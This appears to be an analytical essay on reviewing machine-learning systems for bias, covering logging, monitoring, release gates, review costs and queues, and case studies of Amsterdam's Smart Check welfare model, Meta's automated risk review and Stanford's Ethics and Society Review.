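Code repositories provide evidence that doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations turn principles such as fairness into working parts of a system. About 34 of the studies dealt with deployment and 30 with monitoring, but only one dealt with labelling data. The choice of studies depended partly on judgement. Two reviewers read the full texts, agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and settled many cases by discussion.

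One of the review's main findings is that teams rarely log fairness measures. A log is a running record that a program keeps of its settings and results. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence. It examines 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, all of which had shown some interest in responsible AI.

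Only 118 of the 5,733 calls these 85 projects made to responsible-AI libraries, or 2.1%, concerned fairness. That share makes fairness look more neglected than it was, because projects with privacy tools called them almost 200 times each on average. Counting projects is more informative. Fourteen used a fairness tool, compared with 26 that used one for privacy and 47 that used one to explain a model's outputs.

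Foalem and colleagues examined a sample of 340 logging statements from machine-learning projects. They found that 17 recorded model performance and 48 recorded training settings. None of their categories covered fairness, but they could not classify 11 of the statements. If none of the 340, including those 11, concerned fairness, the true share of such statements in these projects is probably below 1%.

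Haste is a weak explanation for this. Logging a model's accuracy takes a line or two of code, and logging it for each group takes little more once the team knows who belongs to which group. Getting that information can be hard, particularly for lenders that withhold it from their model builders. Some organisations don't ask for the work. When the researchers asked whether logging supported responsible AI, only 12 people replied, and one practitioner among them wrote, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

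Missing logs also slow later reviews. A reviewer who wants to know when a gap between groups appeared can find out from a good log in minutes. Without one, the team must find the old data and model versions and rerun the models on that data.

Nirujan and colleagues also cite an analysis of 53,925 repositories as evidence that few teams monitor their models after release, but the original study supports a narrower claim. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) analysed only 969 projects. It started with 53,925 that depended on one of eight tools for managing machine learning, then excluded tutorials, little-used projects and those not written in Python.

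Among these, 447 used Weights & Biases and 400 used MLflow, both of which mainly track training runs. Only 23 used Evidently AI and five used Deepchecks, which test data and models and can monitor them after release. Twenty-four projects ran any of the eight tools as part of GitHub's automated testing and release process, where a check could block a release.

We can probably learn little about banks from these numbers, because banks' code is private. Many public projects also have no real users, so they have nothing to monitor. But Zampetti and colleagues note that MLflow needs only a few added lines of code, while tools that organise the whole workflow require developers to restructure their code. If convenience explains some of the difference, a fairness check will spread faster when it is built into a tool that people already use.

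### Silent failures and alert fatigue

A biased model keeps running and gives wrong answers that look right, whereas ordinary software often crashes when it fails. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people from banking, e-commerce and other industries. One team discovered after several months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. If the lost records had come mainly from one group of customers, the next model would have served that group worse, with no error message.

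Some of these teams compared results across countries or types of customer, which uses the same calculation as comparing them by sex or race. Others never built a way to measure real-world outcomes because they prioritized developing models.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Sixty per cent said they usually find and fix a problem within two days. But most of the problems they described were poor accuracy, slow responses or overloaded computers, and only about 8% concerned fairness. A lender that must wait for repayments before comparing error rates can't find and fix a fairness problem that quickly.

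Several practitioners complained of false alarms and alert fatigue. Only about a third of the sample answered the question on difficulties, so the survey can't show how common these problems are. But a simple calculation makes the complaints plausible. Suppose the lender runs 40 fairness checks a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and two real problems arise in a year. Staff would get about 104 false alarms and two true ones that year, so about 98% of alerts would be false.

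One of the teams in the focus groups acts only when several signals change together, which it said gives "a much cleaner signal". The lender could do something similar by waiting until the same check fails two weeks running. If chance results in one week don't affect the next, false alarms would fall to about five a year. A real gap would persist and eventually set off the alarm, but at least a week later. That delay is reasonable for most fairness problems, which build up over months.

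There is little evidence that monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only 9 tested monitoring on a live system.

### Checks written as code

Teams can also save time by writing some of the rules as code. A program then checks each new version of a model and blocks its release if a required result is missing or outside set limits. Nirujan and colleagues describe several such systems, including one in which a model can't move to the next stage until the team has supplied the required evidence.

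The lender could have a program confirm that the team has reported approvals and errors for every group, that each group has enough cases, and that no selection-rate ratio is below 0.8. A person would review only versions that failed these checks or met another trigger. The program could also check that someone had written down a reason for choosing the prediction target, but it couldn't judge whether the reason was good.

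If prepared evidence cut the delay for each review from two and a half weeks to one week, the break-even rule's threshold would fall from about 16% to 10%, and more projects would be worth reviewing.

Some of the systems in the review apply stricter release checks to riskier models. A low-risk model only has to pass automated tests, while a high-risk one also needs a fairness evaluation, an explanation of how it works and a person's approval. Laws use the same kind of trigger. Here too, the trigger is weak if the team rates its own project, because a low rating automatically removes the human check.

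Code also makes rules look more settled than they are. Somebody has to turn "treat groups fairly" into a measure and a limit, and Nirujan and colleagues point out that people interpret such principles differently and that rules go out of date. A program will enforce a bad threshold as strictly as a good one. Few of the mechanisms they reviewed have been tested for long in real use, so the time savings are more certain than the benefits for fairness.

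### Whether approvals slow software releases

The best-known evidence on approvals comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports its early results. Organisations that required approval from an outside manager or committee released changes less often, took longer to release each one, and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as everyone else's. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

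This is the strongest evidence that review takes time without bringing any benefit, but it is only a correlation. A company may set up an approval committee because its releases keep going wrong. The answers also came from people describing their own workplaces.

A larger difficulty is that the surveys count a change as a failure only when it damages the service and needs a quick repair, such as a return to the old version. Suppose the lender releases 20 versions of its loan software in a year. Two crash, and five others run smoothly but wrongly reject good borrowers from group B. The failure rate is 10%. A review that corrected all five unfair versions would leave the rate at 10%, so the survey would show the delay it caused but not its benefit.

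The finding about who reviews carries over better. A committee that reads a summary of a code change usually knows less about it than another programmer on the team. Bias reviewers may have the same disadvantage if they see only a form. But they can bring knowledge that the team lacks, such as how branch staff recorded late payments, while a colleague on the same team would probably miss the same problems as everyone else on it. The DORA result is a good argument against distant approval committees but a weaker one against review by someone with relevant expertise.

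DORA's researchers also favour small, frequent releases, because a small change is easier to check and to reverse. But releasing models frequently makes it harder to test them for fairness. If the lender released a new model every week, each version would decide only about 90 applications from group B, too few to compare error rates reliably. The lender could release changes to its website every day, but it should keep each model in use long enough to test it, or test new versions on past applications.

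### Whether late fixes cost more

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined records from 171 software projects and found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently take much more effort than fixing it soon after it arose. This weakens a common argument for early review, that problems become much harder to fix as a project goes on. It also gives managers reason to doubt anyone who justifies an early bias review by claiming that a late fix takes 100 times as much effort.

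The study measured only the effort of fixing software, however, and fixing bias late has two other consequences. The first is harm to people before the fix. The invented lender's model rejects good borrowers in group B twice as often as those in group A, so each month about 30 good borrowers in group B are refused loans that they would have received at group A's rate. Removing the variable responsible might take a developer one day either before or after release, but if the lender finds the problem six months after release, about 180 people will have been refused loans.

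The other is that some problems in machine learning require a team to start again. A badly chosen target can require new labels, training and tests. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, describe a smaller case, a customer-support chatbot whose first prototype drew on the company's manuals. Its answers often differed from what support staff did, and the developers redesigned the system. A support worker might have spotted this problem, which wasn't bias, before anyone built the prototype.

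People may also leave a problem unfixed if they learn of it late, as most participants who received late warnings did in the Retrograde experiment. This risk is a better reason to check early than the cost of late repairs.

### What compliance is expected to cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000–7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, or around 4% of the system's assumed cost of about €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000–7,500. An organisation using the system would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

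Reviewing every rejection takes the lender's officer about 700 hours a year. The €8,000 oversight estimate would pay for that time at about €11 an hour, far below the average cost of labour in the EU. The estimate must therefore be based on staff reviewing only some decisions, or reviewing them very briefly.

The per-system figures also leave out most of the cost of setting up a quality-management system, the company-wide procedures that the Act requires. A study for the Commission estimated the setup cost at €193,000–330,000 for a firm starting from nothing. A company with 20 high-risk models could spread that cost across them, at about €10,000–17,000 each, but a start-up with one model would have to pay it all. Many larger firms already have such procedures.

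These estimates include the cost of the work but not of the delay it causes. For the invented lender, delaying a release cost twice as much as the reviewers' time, so an official figure of 4% could greatly understate what a review costs a company in a hurry. The estimates could also overstate the cost, because they don't subtract savings from problems that a review prevents. They are forecasts made before the law took its final form, and nobody can compare them with actual costs yet because the high-risk duties have not started.

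### When software is quick to write

AI tools have changed which part of a project takes the longest. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more code changes and that review time rose by 91%. Companies that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI speeds up writing code but not reviewing it.

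The same thing seems to be happening in monitoring. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found that software now does most of the work of observing models and detecting and reporting problems. People still do much of the work of choosing what to monitor, diagnosing problems and deciding how to respond. Neither source specifically covers reviews for bias, but such reviews depend on the same kind of judgement.

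Delays can grow quickly even if each review takes no longer than before. Suppose the lender has one review team, which takes a week on average to review a project and receives 26 projects a year. The team is busy half the time. The standard formula for queues assumes that projects arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. Under that formula, a project waits about a week on average before its review starts. If AI tools raise the number of projects to 47 a year, the team is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is about nine weeks.

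With a wait that long, the break-even rule would justify a review only if the chance of a problem exceeded about 47%, and the chance is 31% among the projects that the lender's trigger flags. A second team sharing the queue would cut the average wait to about two days. So when people complain that review is slow, a manager should first find out how much of the delay is waiting, because hiring another reviewer may save more time than weakening the review.

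Companies may prefer to automate the reviewing as well, and Meta has moved toward this partly to speed up decisions. Language models can gather results and draft a report, which would help shorten the review queue, but they are less dependable at judging whether a model should pass. Nirujan and colleagues cite research in which a language model's judgment changed when the same prompts and examples appeared in a different order. A lender that used a language model to approve releases would have to test it as well as the model under review, and retest it whenever the vendor updated it.

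### The case for releasing sooner

Delay can itself be unfair. A new model usually replaces an existing practice, often decisions made by people with biases of their own, and that practice continues while reviewers examine the model. In the Colorado child-protection trial, children whose social workers saw a risk score seemed to have fewer hospital admissions for injury. If the benefit was real, each month spent on review before the score was introduced meant more injured children, a harm that no budget would have included.

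Suppose loan officers at the invented lender now reject 25% of the 240 good borrowers who apply from group B each month, and a new model would reject 15%. The model would approve 24 more of them a month. If a review delayed the model by two and a half weeks, the loan officers would reject about 14 more good borrowers in that time than the model would have.

The calculation assumes that the model is fairer, which is what the review is supposed to find out. If the model would in fact reject 35%, it would turn away 24 more good borrowers a month than the officers do, or 288 if nobody noticed for a year. A review that finds 60% of such problems would prevent about 173 of these rejections on average. On these figures, the review helps more good borrowers than it hurts if the chance that the model is worse exceeds about 7%, or about 24% if the project has to queue and the whole delay is ten weeks.

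Advocates of speed are therefore right about long queues and models that are very likely to be an improvement, but their case is weaker when nobody has measured the old practice. A model can also make decisions fairer in one respect and less fair in another, as happened in the European hiring and lending experiment. The lender can avoid some of the delay by measuring its officers' decisions by group while the developers build the model, so the comparison is ready when the model is.

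The lender can also run the new model during the review without acting on its output. One of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed already makes predictions for part of its traffic and doesn't use them. A month of this would show how many people in each group the model would approve and where it disagrees with the loan officers. It wouldn't show whether applicants the officers rejected would have repaid. To find out, the lender could let the new model decide a small, random share of applications, and increase that share once the results by group look acceptable.

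## Three cases of project review

Amsterdam tried a new model on live cases before deciding whether to keep it, much as the lender could. That project, Meta's product reviews and Stanford University's reviews of research proposals are examples of people judging whole systems before general use. They show who did the reviewing, at what stage, and whether anyone could reject a project. None of the three had a comparison group, so they can't show how much bias such reviews prevent on average.

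### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. The city gave its records to three news organisations, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts what they found.

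The team chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular facts about an applicant. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The training data was a weaker point. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organisations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

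The city also had to choose a fairness measure. It decided that each group should have the same share of members wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table shows how the first model performed on this measure and three others.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
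| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. On the city's measure, the model was about 1.3 times as likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant as a Dutch one. Among people who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, it was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant.

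The first serious objection came before anyone had tested for bias. In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and people who represent their interests. After three meetings, the city had reduced the number of variables and dropped age, but the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city continued with the approval of its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

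In May 2022 the team ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also measured the caseworkers' own decisions, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

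The team responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose past investigators labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. Counting each of the 60 as about 0.92 of a case and each of the 50 as 1.1 brings both totals to 55. The remaining 40 non-Western applicants get a weight of 1.125 and the remaining 50 Western applicants get 0.9, which brings both of those totals to 45. In the weighted data, nationality and the label are no longer linked.

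On the city's measure, the reweighted model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally. The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, remained. The gap grew for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew on the table's last measure. But internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to go ahead with a live pilot.

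Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal treatment by nationality could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women or those in certain postcodes. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The city combined the model with decision oversight, in which one employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to prevent automation bias.

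The model failed on both fairness and usefulness. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

It isn't clear why. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why the direction of the bias changed. Too much reweighting could have reversed the bias by nationality, but the team had not reweighted by sex. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time.

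Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is less than three months of the predicted savings, though that prediction assumed the model would work. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use without explaining why the city stopped, and still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

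### Whether the review worked

Supporters of staged review can point out that the city found the problems and ended the project before adopting the model permanently. The live pilot was essential because the corrected model had passed its test on past applications. Some of the people the model wrongly flagged during the pilot may have faced needless investigations, but a full launch would have affected many more.

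De Zwart and the Participation Council saw the same events as the city's failure to listen. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". If the city had accepted the council's advice in March 2022, it would have stopped the project 20 months earlier and saved part of the money.

The pilot doesn't settle this dispute, because the council was asking whether it is right to score every applicant when about 3% commit fraud, a question that can't be resolved by testing. The city stopped the pilot because of bias and poor performance, and might well have kept a model that did better. The council did predict the bias, though. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the possibility of discrimination was one of its reasons for opposing the pilot.

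Stopping the model also returned the work to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said this was "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. If a review can reject only the new system, it favours the old one, however unfair the old one is.

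The city could have asked its elected council in 2021 whether it wanted to profile welfare applicants at all. That would have taken a meeting, and the city would have needed the bias tests only if the council said yes.

Amsterdam was unusually willing to look for bias and publish what it found, so its experience is weak evidence of how often other organisations would stop a project. But the case shows that a model can pass a careful test on past data and then treat groups unfairly in use.

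### Meta's automated risk review

Meta reviews new products and features before launch, more for privacy and safety than for bias. It still faces the same problem of deciding which projects people should examine. The company has moved much of the review work from people to software.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that identified risks and listed requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements.

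People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta's Irish headquarters would still make decisions about products and data in the European Union.

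Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges their teams partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need to use more AI and have people check it.

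Writing for the campaign group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) raised a different objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, arguing that software trained on Meta's past reviews would repeat its past approvals and could not recognise new risks. They cite Facebook's past decision to let advertisers choose which racial groups would see housing advertisements, and say the company should have assessed the discriminatory effect first. A system that learned from that approval might approve something similar. Their claim that AI can't find new risks is too strong for today's models, but their point about past approvals still holds if Meta judges its software by how often it agrees with earlier reviewers.

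In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. An internal memo attributed the cuts to the move from manual reviews to a more automated process. Meta therefore has fewer people available if the software sends more work to human staff.

Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does the first review, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Manual processes are meant to be "the fallback". Experts used to spend hours gathering information before a review could start, and Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. The software also scans proposals and code during development, when problems are easier to fix.

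These are plausible benefits, but Protti gives no figures for the time saved, the risks missed or how often experts overrule the software. "Double checking" could mean reading every automated decision or only a few.

An audit would have to be large to be reassuring. Suppose Meta makes 20,000 assessments a year and automates 18,000 of them. If auditors examine 300 of the automated assessments at random and find no missed risks, the true rate of missed risks could still be about 1%, or 180 projects a year. A missed risk could also matter far more on a product with a billion users than on an internal tool, so auditors should examine a larger share of the products with the widest reach.

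Evidence since then is suggestive at best. In November 2026, employees raised concerns that Meta's AI agent Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). A privacy review should look for this kind of fault, but no published evidence links it to the automated process, and human reviewers might have missed it too.

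Meta's moderation of users' posts is a rough parallel. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports staff complaints that AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, because an average can improve while results for one language get worse. Moderation errors are also easier to discover than problems a risk review missed, because people notice when their posts disappear and can appeal.

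Smart Check's team could honestly have answered "no" to a questionnaire item on whether the model used nationality or gender, and they had also tried to remove proxies. The model's bias appeared only when people compared its results by group. The main lesson for bias reviews is that automated screening of a questionnaire can catch a banned variable or a missing test but can't show how a model will treat people.

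Automation makes it affordable to check more projects. Suppose an automated check costs the invented lender $1,000, finds 30% of problems and raises the same false alarms as its human reviewers. By the break-even rule, the check is worthwhile if the chance of a problem exceeds about 3%, compared with 16% for a human review. The lender could run it on every project and keep human review for those that meet a trigger. This resembles the arrangement Meta describes, but it depends on someone other than the product team deciding which projects people review.

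### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University reviews AI research much earlier, before researchers receive their funding. It began the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 because US research ethics boards protect study participants but generally don't consider what a finished technology might do to society.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes an ethics review for researchers seeking grants from Stanford's AI institute. Applicants add a statement to their proposal, often about a page long, on who their project could harm and what they will do about it. The institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to ethics review. At least two academics, one of them from outside the project's field, then read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.

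If the panel has serious concerns, the researchers must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding. The institute releases no money until the process ends, but it makes the final funding decision. Feedback takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The most common of these was harm to particular groups, which panellists raised on 11 projects and researchers had raised themselves on seven.

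One large proposal was for an AI tutor designed to maximise students' long-term engagement. The panel noticed that the tutor could learn to concentrate on the students most likely to stay and neglect those from poorer families, who drop out more often. The target was badly chosen, and the panel recognised the danger from the written plan, before there was any data. The researchers promised to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts in educational equity.

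In a survey covering 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their design, with a margin of error from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through it again, but among those whose proposals the panel had not sent back, 37% would do so only if it were compulsory, so many of them would probably skip a voluntary review.

In interviews, researchers reported fewer definite changes. Of the 16 interviewed, four could name something concrete they had changed, and six more expected the review to shape their work later. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy. Another researcher might have made changes had they not already collected the data, which suggests that even a review before funding can come too late. The changes Bernstein and colleagues describe concern privacy, misuse and contact with local experts, so they provide little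 evidence about bias in finished models.

These results probably make the review look better than it was. Researchers reported on themselves, a third of the small projects did not answer the survey, and a few people said they had applied for the grant because of the review. Nobody measured the researchers' habits beforehand or compared them with those of researchers who had no review. The panel could check progress through annual grant reports, but the first-year results don't show whether teams kept their promises.

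The panel's reply seems important because a required statement can easily become a formality. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that researchers often write very little in the ethics statements that conferences request, or leave them out. Stanford had a similar problem at first, when some researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Stanford then began asking them what they would change in the design. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology so that it wouldn't embarrass itself in front of the panel.

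Several researchers wanted more help. A medical researcher said the panel raised concerns without helping to decide how serious each one was. Others asked for examples or more specific questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic. Madaio and colleagues addressed the same need in companies in their work on checklists.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. In a response to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and that 60% could worsen existing inequities. A risk that common is a poor trigger for closer review because it hardly narrows the list. The panel's level of concern was a more selective trigger, leading it to send back 29% of the small proposals in the first year.

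Stanford HAI still runs the review. Its *2026 Seed Grants* asks for a one-page statement with each application for up to $75,000, and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The institute's decision to keep the review suggests that it finds the delay acceptable. But researchers seeking a grant already expect to wait for an answer, so they can absorb a week or two of review more easily than a company with a finished product could.

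### Who could stop a project

| | Smart Check | Meta's risk review | Stanford's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Consultation during design, tests after training, then a live pilot | During development and before launch | After the merit review, before funding |
| What brings in human reviewers | The city planned the tests and consultations for this project | New risks, or a request from the product team | Every proposal the institute wants to fund; serious concern means researchers must reply |
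| Who can stop the project | The official in charge of social affairs | Mostly the product team, under the 2025 plan | The institute, on the panel's advice |
| Known result | Stopped after the pilot | No published rate of missed risks | All 41 first-year proposals supported |

The Participation Council raised the strongest objections in any of the three cases but had no power to act on them. On its advice, the team removed age and other variables, which improved the model. But an advisory group can usually change only what the team is willing to change, and this team was not willing to give up the project.

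Unlike Stanford, Meta moved power away from its reviewers, who could once hold back a launch. Under the 2025 plan, most teams would certify their own compliance, and EMARKETER relayed a report that privacy staff might also lose authority over launch delays. An expert who finds a problem in such a system has to persuade someone whose performance review may depend on launching quickly.

Stanford's panel can't reject a proposal alone, yet researchers answered its questions because they would not receive the money until they did. The power to delay may therefore be enough when the people under review want to finish. A mistaken delay also does less damage than a mistaken veto. The panel never had to recommend rejection in its first year, so we can't tell from that year whether the institute would have followed such advice on a project it badly wanted.

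At the invented lender's costs, a veto that sometimes blocks sound models is better than good advice that managers follow half the time. If managers ignore half of the problems that reviewers report, the break-even threshold doubles from about 16% to about 33%. If reviewers have a veto instead, the threshold is only about 20%, assuming that teams fix every real problem the reviewers find and that each mistaken objection makes the lender abandon a sound model worth $150,000.

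A stopping rule must also specify who has to prove what, as the draft EU bias standard does. In the earlier example with 800 men and 800 women, the true gap in wrongful flags could be from about zero to seven percentage points. The pilot would therefore continue if reviewers had to prove bias, but stop if the team had to prove that the gap was below five points. The people in charge of Smart Check drew different conclusions from its results. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, but wanted to keep testing it. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".
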